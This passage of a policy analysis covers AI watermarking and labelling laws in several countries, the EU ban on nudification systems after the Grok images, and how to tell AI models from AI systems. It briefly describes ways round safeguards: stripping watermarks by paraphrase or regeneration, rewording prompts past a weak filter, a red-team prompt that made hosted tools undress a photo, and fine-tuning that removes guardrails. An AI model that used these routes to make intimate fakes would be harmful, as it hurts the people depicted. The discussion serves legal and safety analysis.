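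Google has some evidence that its own watermarking method, SynthID-Text, does not make writing worse. This method also works by influencing the choice of tokens. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) compared user ratings across nearly 20 million responses from the Gemini chatbot and found no meaningful difference between those with and without the watermark.

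### Putting a watermark into an image or video

Images have far more room than text for a hidden pattern. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers, and a program can change many of them slightly without any visible effect, which it can't do with words.

One approach adds the watermark after generation. A program spreads small changes in brightness or colour across the picture, and a detector combines the evidence from the whole picture. Another approach changes the generation process. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) hid a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. The detector runs the diffusion process backwards to recover the noise, then checks it for the pattern.

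A third method retrains the network that turns a compressed image back into pixels. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Stable Signature*, so that every image from the model carries a signature of 48 bits (ones and zeros). An unmarked picture would match each bit by chance half the time. A detector that requires at least 41 matching bits would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in three million, and would still recognise a marked picture with up to seven damaged bits. In the team's tests, the detector identified over 90% of the model's images after they were cropped to a tenth of the original picture, with a false alarm rate below one in a million.

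A video has even more room for the pattern, because each frame can carry it. The detector can combine evidence from many frames, which helps when a platform compresses the clip heavily.

Image watermarks hold up well under cropping and compression, but someone who wants to remove one often can. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that adds noise to marked pictures and then uses a generative model to clean them up. The attack removed 93% to 99% of one robust kind of watermark while keeping the pictures much the same. The code calls for providers to test against such attacks, but it doesn't require that a watermark survive all of them.

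### Signed metadata

Metadata is simpler. The generator attaches a statement to the file, such as which company's AI made the picture and when. It then computes a hash, a short code that depends on the file's entire content, and signs the statement and the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed them. If somebody changes even one pixel, the hash no longer matches.

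In *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, CEPIC, a trade body for the picture industry, interprets the code's metadata rules as referring to C2PA, the main industry standard. C2PA signatures almost never produce false positives. But a screenshot is a new file without the metadata, and many platforms delete metadata when users upload a picture.

The code requires both methods where it can because metadata is precise but easy to lose, while a watermark stays in the content but detecting it gives only a probable result. When someone copies a chat reply into an email, there is no file to hold metadata, so identification depends on the watermark, and watermarks are weaker in text than in other kinds of content.

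### Where other laws draw the line

California's AI Transparency Act leaves text out of its duties, although its definition of a generative AI system includes text. According to LexBlog, legislators removed the word "text" from the operative provisions. The duties apply to companies whose systems are open to the public in California and attract over a million people a month, as explained in Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These companies must:

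- put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems create;
- offer users the option of a visible one;
- provide a free detection tool;
- require companies that license their systems to keep the disclosures.

An amending law, AB 853, delayed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). From 1 January 2027, platforms that host generative AI systems for download must not knowingly offer systems that don't add the hidden disclosures, CalMatters reports. This rule should cover some smaller image models that fall below the million-user threshold. The Act's details may change again, because legislators were already considering amendments when it took effect, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

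China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Services that could confuse the public, including chatbots and writing tools, must add a visible or audible label, and providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata for this hidden label. If it is missing but the user says the content came from AI, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only finds traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated content. A user can ask a provider for content without a visible label, but the user is then responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

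India dropped text from its rules on "synthetically generated information" while drafting them. The October 2025 draft covered information of any kind, but the final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover only audio, visual and audio-visual content that looks real and depicts a person or event. The content doesn't have to be made with AI, so a convincing fake made with ordinary editing software also counts. Services that let people create such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, attach permanent metadata. The government dropped a draft requirement that the label cover at least 10% of a picture.

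South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to indicate that its output comes from AI, whatever the medium. They can do this partly with a machine-readable mark. Under a stricter rule, they must make the origin clear to the user if the output is sound, images or video that people could hardly tell from reality. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

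| Law | Text | Images, audio and video |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Hidden mark | Hidden mark |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Visible label on unreviewed text about public matters | Disclosure of deep fakes |
| California | No duty | Hidden mark, with a visible one as an option |
| China | Visible label from services that could confuse people, and metadata in files | The same |
| India | No duty | Visible or audible label and metadata, if the content looks real |
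| South Korea | Notice that the output comes from AI | The same, and a clear notice if the content looks real |

Suppose a political consultant uses AI to write a false article about a mayor and make a realistic photograph to go with it. In the EU, the AI providers must mark both. The consultant must also label the photograph, and must label the article unless somebody has properly checked it, which seems unlikely for a false story. California's Act requires a large provider to mark only the photograph. India's rules would also cover only the photograph, while China's would require labels on both. In South Korea, the duties fall on the companies that supply the AI, so the consultant would probably have none.

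These definitions all cover AI-generated photographs but differ on whether they cover AI-generated articles. One good reason to exclude text is that the people most likely to publish a false article can paraphrase it first, which can remove a hidden watermark. That doesn't justify exempting text from visible labels, which work equally well on text and pictures. A better argument against labelling all AI text is that so many people now use AI to draft ordinary emails and reports that readers would learn very little from the label. The EU avoids this problem by requiring a visible label on text only when it concerns public matters and nobody has reviewed it.

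### Content that changes its medium

Under these laws, no one has to decide whether a multimodal model is a language model or an image model, because each kind of output has its own rule. But people can easily move content from one medium to another.

An image generator can produce a poster with three paragraphs of false voting instructions. The provider must mark the poster as an image, but the mark is lost if somebody types out the words. It is also unclear which visible label applies. The poster may not be a deep fake if it doesn't imitate an official notice, and its publisher could argue that it is an image, not text. However, the European Commission's definition of text covers characters that people can read for their meaning, which supports treating the poster as text. A screenshot of a chat reply has no image watermark, but it keeps any watermark in the choice of words.

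Slides are another mixed case. A presentation might contain forty bullet points of fifteen words each, several photographs and a chart. Each bullet point is far below the 200-token threshold, but together they exceed it, and the European Commission's code doesn't specify whether to count them separately. The presentation file can at least carry metadata. India avoids the counting problem by excluding presentations made in good faith from its rules.

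An LLM can also write code that draws a picture. The provider of an image generator must mark a chart of invented unemployment figures, but if an LLM writes a short program that draws the same chart on the user's computer, the program is exempt because the guidelines exclude source code. A chatbot that runs the program itself and displays the chart is probably producing an image in the legal sense, since that is what the user sees. The exclusion also covers markup languages, including HTML, which is used to write web pages. However, the code of practice lists HTML files as an example of text that needs two layers of marking. The two documents are compatible only if the words on a web page count as text and the instructions around them count as code.

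Interactive 3D worlds fit the categories least well. The guidelines treat virtual reality as video, because the user sees a sequence of images, but they don't require marks on the 3D shapes from which a computer draws those images. Providers may also leave live scenes unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible, nobody records the scenes and the user knows they are artificial. A player could still record a realistic scene with screen-capture software and post it as news, and the clip would have no mark even though the provider might have complied with the guidelines. China lists virtual scenes as a separate kind of content and requires a label on the opening screen, but a clip from the middle would not show that label.

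### The eight test systems

The table applies the EU rules as interpreted in the guidelines and code. The last column assumes that each system has more than a million monthly users in California.

| System | Hidden mark in the EU | Disclosure by a professional user in the EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text-only LLM | Yes, on text of 200 tokens or more, but not on code | Unreviewed text on public matters | No duty |
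| 2. Multimodal chat model | Yes, with separate rules for text and images | The same, and deep fakes | Images only |
| 3. Image-only generator | Yes | Deep fakes | Yes |
| 4. Text-to-video generator | Yes, on pictures and sound | Deep fakes | Yes |
| 5. Image upscaler | Usually not | Rarely | Unclear |
| 6. Diffusion language model | The same as the text-only LLM | The same as the text-only LLM | No duty |
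| 7. Nudification app | Yes | Deep fakes | Yes |
| 8. Spreadsheet formula | No | No | No duty |

An image upscaler is usually exempt from the EU's marking requirement because sharpening counts as standard editing. But if it turns a blurred face into a clear one with invented features, it may have substantially modified the face, in which case the provider would have to mark the picture. In California, the optional visible label covers images that a system has altered, while CalMatters describes the hidden label as applying to content that the system created.

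The maker of the nudification app has to mark its pictures as AI-generated even though another company trained the model, because the duty applies to whoever offers the finished system. This is an advantage over thresholds for training compute, which would not cover the app's maker. But the mark does little to help the person in the picture, and most users of such an app have no duty to label anything because they act privately. The EU addresses these apps through a separate ban.

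The provider of the diffusion language model has the same legal duties as the provider of any other LLM but needs a different watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method makes each green list from the previous token, which a model that fills in words out of order may not have generated yet. The provider could instead use one fixed green list for the whole text. This works whatever order the words are generated in, but an attacker who collects enough of the model's output could work out which words are on the list and avoid them.

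## Definitions based on a prohibited function

The EU's ban on systems that make fake nude pictures of real people began to apply on 2 December 2026. It depends on whether people can use a system for this kind of abuse, not on how the system works, how general it is or how much compute its developer used.

### The Grok images

The ban was a late addition. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that mostly delayed and simplified existing duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the proposal contained no such ban. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026.

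In the meantime, the social network X had begun letting users edit pictures with the chatbot Grok. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) dates the feature to late December 2025 and describes an "avalanche" of sexualised fakes of women and girls, which users made and shared directly on X.

Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made depend on what counts as one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. That count included images of people in underwear or swimwear. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) refers to thousands of nude images. The two figures are compatible, but the difference matters because the EU's ban covers nudity but not bikinis.

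The European Commission, the British privacy and communications regulators and the Irish data protection authority each opened formal investigations into images such as Grok's, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A joint statement representing 61 privacy authorities expressed particular concern about image and video generation built into social media, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*. By May, X had limited Grok's image feature to paying subscribers and blocked pictures of real people in "revealing clothing" in some countries, but Euronews (2026) found that users could still trick it.

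Parliament approved the ban in June. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the negotiations, argued that victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding an image, whereas the ban stops the abuse "at source" (quoted in Kitson (2026), *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

### The legal test, step by step

The ban comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which adds two points to the prohibited practices in Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Point (ba) concerns intimate material of identifiable people, and point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. Paragraphs 1a and 1b then narrow both points or one of them. For a provider, the test under point (ba) works roughly as follows:

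1. Does the system generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity? If not, the ban doesn't apply.
2. Has the person explicitly consented to that particular use? If so, the material is lawful under point (ba).
3. If the system only edits existing intimate material, does the edit expose more of the body or change the sexual activity? If not, paragraph 1b exempts it.
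4. Is making the prohibited material the system's intended purpose? If so, the provider may not offer the system in the EU.
5. If it isn't, is the material still a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification? If not, the provider may offer the system.
6. If it is, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards? If not, the ban applies.

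The recitals explain several of these terms. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, not to the setting, so a convincing nude depiction of a colleague is covered even if it is set on the moon. The depiction doesn't have to match the person's real body. The term excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies. "Intimate parts" means mainly the genitals, the anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts.

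A partly nude picture that reveals none of these parts is outside the ban unless it shows sexual activity. Point (ba) therefore does not prohibit putting a colleague in an opaque bikini, although this was one of the uses of Grok that people objected to. A transparent bikini may bring the picture under the ban because the parts it is supposed to cover may be visible. The narrower definition leaves virtual fitting rooms for swimwear outside the ban, along with many images that their subjects would find humiliating.

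Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. Consent to a nude photograph does not cover an AI video based on it. The recitals allow doctors to use such systems for diagnosis and treatment when a patient cannot consent, as in an emergency.

Point (bb) applies regardless of consent and does not require an identifiable person. This is necessary because, as INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) points out, generative tools can create abuse material without starting from a photograph of a real child. The exception for edits that expose nothing more does not apply, but there is an exception for people with a legal right under national law to make such material, which can include police investigators and teams testing a model's safeguards.

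### The separate test for users

A deployer violates the ban only by using a system *for the purpose* of making prohibited material. An architect who draws houses with a badly protected image generator doesn't violate it, even though the provider should not be selling that generator. A deployer who generates prohibited material by accident doesn't violate it either. But a deployer who gets around good safeguards to make such material is liable even if the provider isn't.

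Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writes that the ban on such use also covers private individuals. This is probably too broad, because the exemption for purely personal activity applies here too. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is most likely not a deployer. The company that supplied the app has violated the AI Act, while the teenager's conduct falls under criminal law, which differs between countries.

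### A dedicated app and a careless photo editor

A nudification app is the simplest case. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's instructions and advertising, so there is little doubt about the purpose of an app advertised as able to undress anyone in a photograph. A clause in its terms requiring users to respect other people's privacy would not change that purpose.

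The provider's best defence would be consent. The recitals require a system intended for such material to have appropriate means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent. A checkbox where the uploader claims to have permission would probably not be enough. But software that produces nudes of real people could be lawful if, for example, it let adult performers make pictures of themselves after checking their identity.

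Suppose the app's maker instead deletes the advertising and renames the product "Body Editor". The intended purpose is now harder to prove, but the app still produces nudes on request, so it fails steps 5 and 6. Without those steps, the maker could easily avoid the prohibition by rebranding.

Those steps also bring general products into scope. One example is a photo editor that changes backgrounds and clothes and has a filter that blocks only the word "naked". A user who writes "same pose, no clothes" gets a nude picture. The result is foreseeable because people obviously try this, and reproducible because the prompt works every time. The user has not modified the product, and a one-word filter is not an adequate safeguard. The provider therefore violates the ban even if nearly all its customers edit holiday photographs. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver,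 2026), the ban then applies to the part of the system that generates the prohibited content, so the provider could presumably disable or repair that feature and keep selling the rest.

A system with a better filter is harder to classify. If the filter stops 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 50 differently worded requests still has a 64% chance of at least one success. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recitals don't specify whether to measure that likelihood per request or per determined user. Since they call for providers to consider foreseeable ways around the safeguards, measuring it per determined user seems closer to the law's purpose.

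### Open-weight models

An open-weight model has parameters, or weights, that anyone can download. Many parts of the AI Act exempt free and open-source releases, but Alexandersson notes that this exemption doesn't extend to prohibited practices. However, Article 5 bans AI *systems*, and a model without an interface isn't usually a system. Alexandersson considers it unclear whether distributing the weights alone falls under the ban.

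The recitals suggest that legislators at least had such releases in mind, because they make a provider's duty to correct misuse depend on how it distributes the system, "such as open-source releases". The recitals also list possible safeguards, but only some work for a downloaded model. A developer can remove nude pictures from the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests, and the effects of both measures remain in the weights. Prompt filters, abuse detection and account bans require a service the developer controls.

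In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban but warned against making open-source developers liable for every possible misuse. They wanted liability to fall on whoever removes the safeguards. Köver thinks the final text does this, since someone who deliberately modifies an open model in this way has created a new system and is responsible for it.

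That reading fits the condition about "significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. The nudification app in the earlier calculation used one ten-thousandth as much image data as the original training. The modification is tiny by that measure, but the app's maker still had to collect nude pictures and run a training program, which most users would not do. It would be reasonable to call this significant. Rewording a prompt or switching off a filter in a menu is not a significant modification. Loading an add-on that somebody else has trained falls in between, and it may be the most common method.

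Many people use open models through websites that run them, so some of the argument about bare weights is irrelevant. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, July 2026) describes tests by the nonprofit AI Forensics of tools on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The testers uploaded a picture of a woman to the nine most popular image-editing tools with the prompt "Same pose, same face, but topless," and seven produced the image. Only 3% of the tools that AI Forensics audited had any moderation.

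These tools have an interface and run in the cloud, so they are systems in the ordinary sense. A six-word request is not a technical modification. If the tools still behave this way, whoever offers them in the EU is probably violating the ban. It is less certain whether that includes Hugging Face or only the person who set up the tool. The test took place four months before the ban applied, so it is evidence of how much had to change, not of how well the ban works.

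### Explicit text about a real person

A text-only LLM can write a sexually explicit story about a named teacher and make it sound like an eyewitness account. The ban in point (ba) doesn't cover this, because it lists images, video, audio "or similar material", and the recitals connect realism to a credible depiction of someone's face, voice or body. A written story has none of these. Point (bb) relies on a 2011 directive whose definitions concern visual depictions and live performances, so it doesn't cover stories either. The teacher might still be able to sue for defamation or harassment.

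The ban covers image and video generators without defining them. It describes a result that the system must not produce, and its application depends on whether the provider intended or tolerated that result. The ban therefore treats a nudification app the same way whether it contains a transformer or a U-Net, unlike the sample clause on "transformer-based" models. It would also cover a future generator that uses neither transformers nor diffusion.

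The ban still depends partly on the kind of content, since it would cover the teacher's story if "text" were on the list. But producing a listed kind of content is only the first condition, so image generators that cannot depict real people, or that reliably refuse to undress them, remain legal.

### Similar laws elsewhere

Britain's approach covers a narrower purpose but a wider range of technology. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. This includes programs and information in electronic form. A file of retrained weights therefore counts, which avoids the European dispute about models and systems. An ordinary image model with poor filters doesn't count, because nobody made it for that use.

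The government later amended the same bill to require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours. In October, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) described the 48-hour rule as newly enacted, which implies that the bill has become law, though individual offences can take effect later.

Australia regulates the services instead. Its 2024 standard for "designated internet services", which took effect that December, has a category for services that let users generate material with machine learning and that could produce certain seriously harmful material. A service is outside the category if its controls make that risk immaterial. Services in the category must assess and reduce the risk. Sites that distribute models have separate duties. The standard can apply to text as well as pictures.

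The Australian regulator has used the standard against nudification tools. A British company withdrew its nudification services from Australia after the regulator issued a formal warning in 2025. Hugging Face also changed its terms to require people who upload models to take steps to reduce misuse. AI Forensics ran its test after that change, which suggests that new terms achieve little unless somebody checks the tools.

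American states use very different tests to decide which AI systems to prohibit. Since 1 January 2026, Texas has prohibited developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The maker of an app that removes clothes from photos of people but also changes their hair colour could argue that producing such images was not the sole intent. The law also covers systems that hold sexual text conversations while imitating a child, so a ban on a function can include text.

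A Minnesota measure, first introduced in 2025, would in its original form forbid anyone who controls a website or app to let people use it to nudify a picture of an identifiable person, regardless of the owner's intent or safeguards. Penalties would be up to $500,000 for each use. Under California's AB 621, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, a company that keeps providing essential services to a deepfake pornography site 30 days after receiving evidence about it is presumed to be knowingly helping the site.

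| Law | What brings a tool into scope | A general image editor with poor safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5 | Intended for the material, or foreseeably produces it without adequate safeguards | Banned |
| UK, child abuse image tools | Made or adapted for the purpose | Not covered |
| Australia, 2024 standard | Can produce the material, unless the risk is immaterial | Must reduce the risk |
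| Texas | Developed or distributed with that sole intent | Not covered |
| Minnesota, as introduced | Lets people nudify a picture of an identifiable person | Banned, and so is one with good safeguards that fail |

An intent test is easy to apply to an app that advertises its purpose, but it would not have covered Grok, which X sold as a general chatbot. The Minnesota test would have covered Grok, but it would also make even the most careful provider liable if a single clever user got around its safeguards. The EU's test handles both problems best, but its reach depends on how "adequate" is interpreted.

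### Whether the ban can work

Providers had little help in interpreting that word before the ban applied. The European Commission published draft guidelines only on the day the ban began, and they are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. A company that misinterprets the word can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This uncertainty is a real weakness under Schuett's requirement of precision.

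A fixed list of safeguards would be clearer, but it would soon be out of date, and providers could follow it while knowing that their product still undressed people in images. Comparison with competitors also helps define the standard. Stan notes that ChatGPT and Gemini mostly refuse the kind of request that seven popular tools accepted, so a provider whose editor accepts it cannot seriously claim to match the state of the art. The uncertainty mainly affects companies whose filters work most of the time, and the regulator can ask them for better filters before it considers a fine.

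Enforcement is a bigger problem. Cuatrecasas explains that the AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. Grok on X qualifies on both grounds. A small nudification app built on another developer's open model does not, so member state authorities supervise it.

Those authorities are unevenly prepared. In mid-2026, Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* found that only eight of the 27 EU countries had designated an authority, and a regulator in Luxembourg said it could not enforce the AI Act until the national law passed. Germany's Federal Network Agency has more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, Köver reports. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper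 framework, according to The Brussels Times.

The maximum fine is also much lower for small firms. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that small and medium-sized companies pay at most the lower of the two amounts. An app with a yearly turnover of €2 million therefore risks no more than €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to leave the market would hurt the firm more, but only if the authority could find the owner.

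That will often be difficult. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women and four men in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 had pages on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification app next to a politician's biography or portrait. Most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, and want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have their own duties.

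On the day the ban began, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask three of these intermediaries, Google, Apple and Meta, what they do to keep nudification apps off their services. Victims can also complain to an authority or go to court, which helps where the national authority isn't ready. These measures won't stop a determined person with a downloaded model, but they can make the apps harder to find and pay for, which should matter most for schoolchildren and other casual users who wouldn't know how to run a model themselves.

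### The eight test systems

The table applies the EU ban to providers and assumes that the image and video generators accept photographs of real people or can otherwise depict them.

| System | Banned? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Text-only LLM | No | Produces only text |
| 2. Multimodal chat model | Only without adequate safeguards | Can foreseeably undress people in its images |
| 3. Image-only generator | Only without adequate safeguards | The same |
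| 4. Text-to-video generator | Only without adequate safeguards | The same, and it may imitate a voice |
| 5. Image upscaler | Usually not | Sharpening exposes nothing more |
| 6. Diffusion language model | No | Produces only text |
| 7. Nudification app | Yes | Intended purpose |
| 8. Spreadsheet formula | No | Produces only scores |

This is the only test so far that bans the nudification app but not a well-protected image generator. It does not address the spreadsheet formula or a language model that helps with hacking, because it covers only one kind of abuse.

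The upscaler can perform the prohibited function in one situation, when someone gives it a nude photograph with pixelated intimate parts and it replaces the pixelation with realistic skin. This increases the exposure even if the invented details are wrong, because the recitals don't require the result to match the person's real body. If the upscaler could do this reliably, its provider would need safeguards, perhaps a filter that recognises pixelated nudes and leaves them unchanged.

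## Products that combine text, image and video models

The EU's ban on nudification tools applies to finished systems, so a regulator does not need to determine which model inside an app generated a fake nude. Other rules do depend on which model produced an output, and companies now combine text, image and video models in ways that can hide this.

### One request, two products

Suppose a user types "make a poster of the mayor" into a chat product. In the first of two common designs, several models share the work:

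1. The app adds its standing instructions, the system prompt, to the request and passes both to an LLM.
2. The LLM expands the request into a full description, with the mayor smiling outside the town hall under the words "Meet the Mayor". It writes this in a fixed format that the app's software recognises as an order to run another program. Engineers call this a tool call.
3. The software sends the description to a separate image model, which makes the picture.
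4. A filter checks the picture and either blocks it or lets it through.
5. The app adds a hidden mark and displays the poster.

Google's service for Veo 3 begins in a similar way, with an LLM that rewrites each prompt.

In the second design, one model, such as LongCat-Next, performs steps 2 and 3, and a decoder turns its image tokens into pixels. The app can still filter and mark the result, but the model doesn't have to write a description of the poster. Users may be unable to tell which design a product uses. OpenAI, for example, would not disclose how its Images 2.0 model generates pictures.

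| Stage | First product | Second product | A rule that could apply here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | The LLM | The multimodal model | Executive Order 14319, for models that answer in words |
| Drawing the poster | The image model | The same multimodal model | The EU's duties for general-purpose models |
| Checking the poster | The filter | The filter | The EU's nudification ban, which requires adequate safeguards |
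| Delivering the poster | The whole app | The whole app | The EU's marking duty |

Suppose a US federal agency buys the first product and finds that it keeps drawing female mayors as men, because a developer wanted it to. If the developer trained the LLM to write "a man in his fifties", that description is an LLM output and violates the executive order's neutrality rule. If the LLM wrote "a woman" but the image model's developer had trained the image model to draw a man anyway, the order probably doesn't apply. The agency would need a record of the tool calls to find out which happened. It wouldn't need that record for the second product, because the model that drew the mayor also answers in words and is therefore an LLM under the order.

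Compute thresholds have a similar effect. In the first product, the LLM may be a frontier model under California's law while the image model falls far below the threshold. In the second, the frontier model also generates the images.

### Where a model ends and a system begins

The AI Act gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems. It defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". Under Recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. This doesn't settle whether a filter or a system prompt is part of the model.

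In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) tried to draw the boundary between the two. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and searched regulations, standards and policy documents by hand. They counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. Some of the 43 describe a model as the product of training, and others as a representation of something, such as the outside world or the training data.

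Most official definitions go back to the OECD, which borrowed from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a model is a machine's knowledge of how the world works. A household robot might use one to predict that food in a closed fridge will spoil, while another part of the robot decides what to do about it. The OECD's 2019 definition was close to this. In 2022 the OECD merged the model with the part that turns inputs into outputs, and by 2024 a single OECD document described models in five ways.

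The OECD admits that people interpret the word "model" differently, and it deliberately left liability out of its definition of a system. That is reasonable for a non-binding text, but the AI Act, which follows the OECD's wording closely, has to assign duties to particular companies.

Companies have not used the words "model" and "system" consistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has issued "system cards" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters in the product.

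Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as "trained parameters and their architecture". By architecture they mean the exact calculation that uses the parameters, not a broad family such as the transformer. A system consists of one or more models, an interface with the outside world, and the configuration that connects these with any other parts. The definitions cover only neural networks, so they would not apply to a program whose rules an expert wrote by hand.

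The table applies the proposal to parts that a poster product might contain.

| Part | Does it belong to a model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters of the LLM or image model | Yes | Training set them |
| The user's request | No | It is an input |
| The system prompt | No | It is text, which the app's maker can rewrite |
| The temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens | No | It is a setting |
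| A database of photographs that the product searches | No | It holds data, not trained parameters |
| Intermediate results of the calculation | No | They disappear after use |
| A small add-on from fine-tuning | Yes | Training set its parameters, and it adjusts those of the main model |
| The sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model | Yes, all to one model | They work together on each output |
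| A filter that blocks listed words | No | It has no trained parameters |
| A filter that learned from examples | Disputed | It has trained parameters but a separate job |

The proposal is inconsistent about trained filters. Its tables allow them to be part of the model in some cases, but its discussion of EU law treats output filters as components of the system. The best solution is probably to treat a trained filter as a separate small model inside the system, because it assesses the finished picture separately and could do the same for another generator's pictures.

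Under a further rule, several trained parts form a single model if they work together on one result and none can produce it alone. The image model in the first product can make a poster from the user's own six words, so it is separate from the LLM. In the second product, neither the transformer nor the decoder can turn a request into a picture by itself, so they are one model.

BLIP3o-NEXT is harder to classify. Its transformer predicts image tokens, which a diffusion model uses to make the finished picture. Neither part could make that picture without the other, so they count as one model under the rule. But they divide the work much as the LLM and image model do in the first product, except that the transformer passes tokens to the diffusion model instead of sentences.

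The rule is also unclear when an image generator can work alone but makes poor pictures unless an LLM writes its prompts. It may be easier to check whether the company could replace one part without retraining the other. In the first product, the company could replace the LLM with a competitor's and keep the same image model.

Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools available to an AI agent are part of the system. This matters for the first product, where the LLM calls the image model as a tool. If the image model runs on another company's servers, the app's maker might argue that it is an outside service. That argument should fail for duties that apply to the finished poster, because otherwise the maker could avoid them by renting an image model instead of running one.

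### When the parts come from different companies

Suppose one company trained the LLM, a second trained the image model and a third built the app. In the EU, the first two each have the duties of a general-purpose model provider for their own model, while the app's maker must mark the poster and comply with the nudification ban. According to the European Commission, offering a model through a remote connection or inside an application counts as placing it on the market, just as offering a download does. A company that supplies all the parts has all these duties, and selling the parts together under one name doesn't remove the duties for the models.

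A Chinese case shows that criminal liability can depend on what developers build around a model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's LLM, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the LLM could already write sexual content and that the app merely exposed this ability. The court focused on their changes to the system prompts, their safety settings and the design of the conversations, which it treated as evidence that they had encouraged such content. The developers have appealed.

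Under the proposed definitions, all the features the court examined belong to the system. Sun and colleagues note that their definitions would lead to the same conclusion, so the main benefit here would be a clearer analysis. The maker of a poster app whose system prompt tells the LLM to show every politician in handcuffs would be in much the same position as AlienChat's developers.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but under the European Commission's guidance, a company becomes the provider of the fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold was still in the Commission's published guidance in April 2026. A company above it has to document only its changes and the new training data.

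For example, suppose the app's maker takes an open LLM with 10 billion parameters that learned from 10 trillion text tokens. By the standard formula, the original training took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold is 2 × 10²³. The maker then trains the model to draw posters by showing it a billion pictures. Leaving aside the extra compute for attention, the result depends on the size of the pictures:

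| Picture size in pixels | Tokens per picture | Compute for the modification | Share of the original | Does the app's maker become the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 1,024 | 6.1 × 10²² FLOP | 10% | No |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4,096 | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 41% | Yes |

In both cases, the app's maker has turned a language model into one that also generates images. But with the smaller pictures, it doesn't have to publish a summary of the billion images it used, and the original developer's summary won't include them. An illustrator whose work was among them would learn nothing new. The app's maker must still mark its posters.

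Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. Sun and colleagues point out that light fine-tuning can remove a model's safety guardrails, while much longer training may change its behaviour less. They describe two alternatives. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed, while Hacker and Holweg sort modifications by type and count system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. Legislators could also treat a new kind of output, such as images, as a substantial change, because anyone can see it without knowing how much compute the developer used.

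### Chatbots under the UK's Online Safety Act

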